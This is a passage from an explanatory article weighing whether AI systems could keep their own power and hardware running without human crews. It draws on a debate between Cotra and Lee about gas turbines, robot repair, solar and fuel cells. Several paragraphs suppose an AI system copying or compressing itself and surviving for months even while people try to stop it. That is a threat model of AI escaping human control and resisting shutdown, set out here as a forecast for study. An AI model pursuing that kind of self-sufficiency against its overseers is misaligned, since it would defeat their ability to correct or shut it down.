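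With cooling included, 30 MW could power roughly 20,000 AI chips, which is probably enough to run many copies of a large model. Cotra also expects that AI systems could compress themselves into smaller models to fit more copies on the same hardware, which would reduce the power each copy needs. But xAI's first Memphis cluster had five times as many chips when it opened in 2024, and its successors are far larger. An AI system limited to one turbine would fall behind any rival that still had human help.

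This reply therefore holds for survival over several months but not over many years. It is also weaker if people are trying to stop the system, because a smaller load does not protect the gas supply.

AI systems also run in many data centers at once, most of them on the public grid, so the failure of one campus would not shut them all down. But the grid depends on its own crews, so a general loss of human cooperation would eventually affect those data centers too.

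### Could robots improve first?

Cotra and Lee disagree most about how soon robots could replace people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their brains than their bodies, so better AI could make them useful quickly. Lee points to the human hand's many touch sensors and precise control of force, and to the cost of repairing robots that break down after a few days or weeks.

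Keeping a gas plant running would require less of robots than running an entire economy. Most breakdowns involve small parts such as valves and sensors, and few require removing the engine. If robots could fix three-quarters of the faults that now need a person, the plant's expected time at full load would rise from 51 days to nearly seven months. If they could fix nine-tenths, it would rise to about 17 months. Neither would require robots to overhaul an engine or make a blade.

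Lee's point about durability also matters less at a single plant. If two robots had to work at all times and each lasted only a week, the plant would use up about 100 robots a year without repairing any. A rich company could afford that, but somebody would have to build and deliver the robots. The plant would save time on turbine maintenance while becoming dependent on robot factories.

Cotra expects AI companies to automate their own supply chain within a couple of years of the technology being ready, because that would make the supply chain faster and cheaper. They have little financial reason to start with plant crews. Thirty mechanics at a 2 GW plant might cost $5 million a year, while the computing earns more than $20 billion. They have more reason to automate depots and foundries, where a shortage of capacity delays new plants. Turbine makers have begun to invest in robots there, but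 GE Aerospace took five years to automate disc scanning.

Much of the necessary knowledge is also hard to obtain. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because experienced workers know things that nobody wrote down. Blade foundries, which keep their furnace settings secret, would pose the same problem. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such work because it's profitable, and that more capable systems could learn by trial and error. Russia's overhaul of an LM6000 without the manufacturer's help somewhat supports her view, though the companies involved already had skilled workers.

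### Do other power sources need less upkeep?

Solar power is the clearest example. Panels have no hot or fast-moving parts and typically lose about half a percent of their output each year. When an inverter fails, the plant loses only a small part of its output. Without a crew, a solar plant with batteries could therefore decline over years, while a gas plant might stop within months.

To supply 200 MW day and night from solar power in a sunny region, a campus would need roughly a gigawatt of panels and around 500 large battery containers, and more to get through cloudy weeks. Building such a plant takes hundreds of workers. Inverters and batteries commonly need replacing after 10 to 15 years, and the batteries' cooling systems can fail much sooner. Almost no large AI campus runs this way today.

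Fuel cells, such as those SpaceX wants to install in Texas, have no turbine blades. But they need a gas supply, and the stacks of cells that generate their electricity have to be replaced when they wear out, usually after about five years. Nuclear plants run for 18 to 24 months between refuelings but employ hundreds of people, including operators who have to be on site at all times.

Switching from turbines to another power source, such as solar panels, also wouldn't stop parts from failing inside the data center, where technicians regularly replace failed chips, pumps, fans and power supplies.
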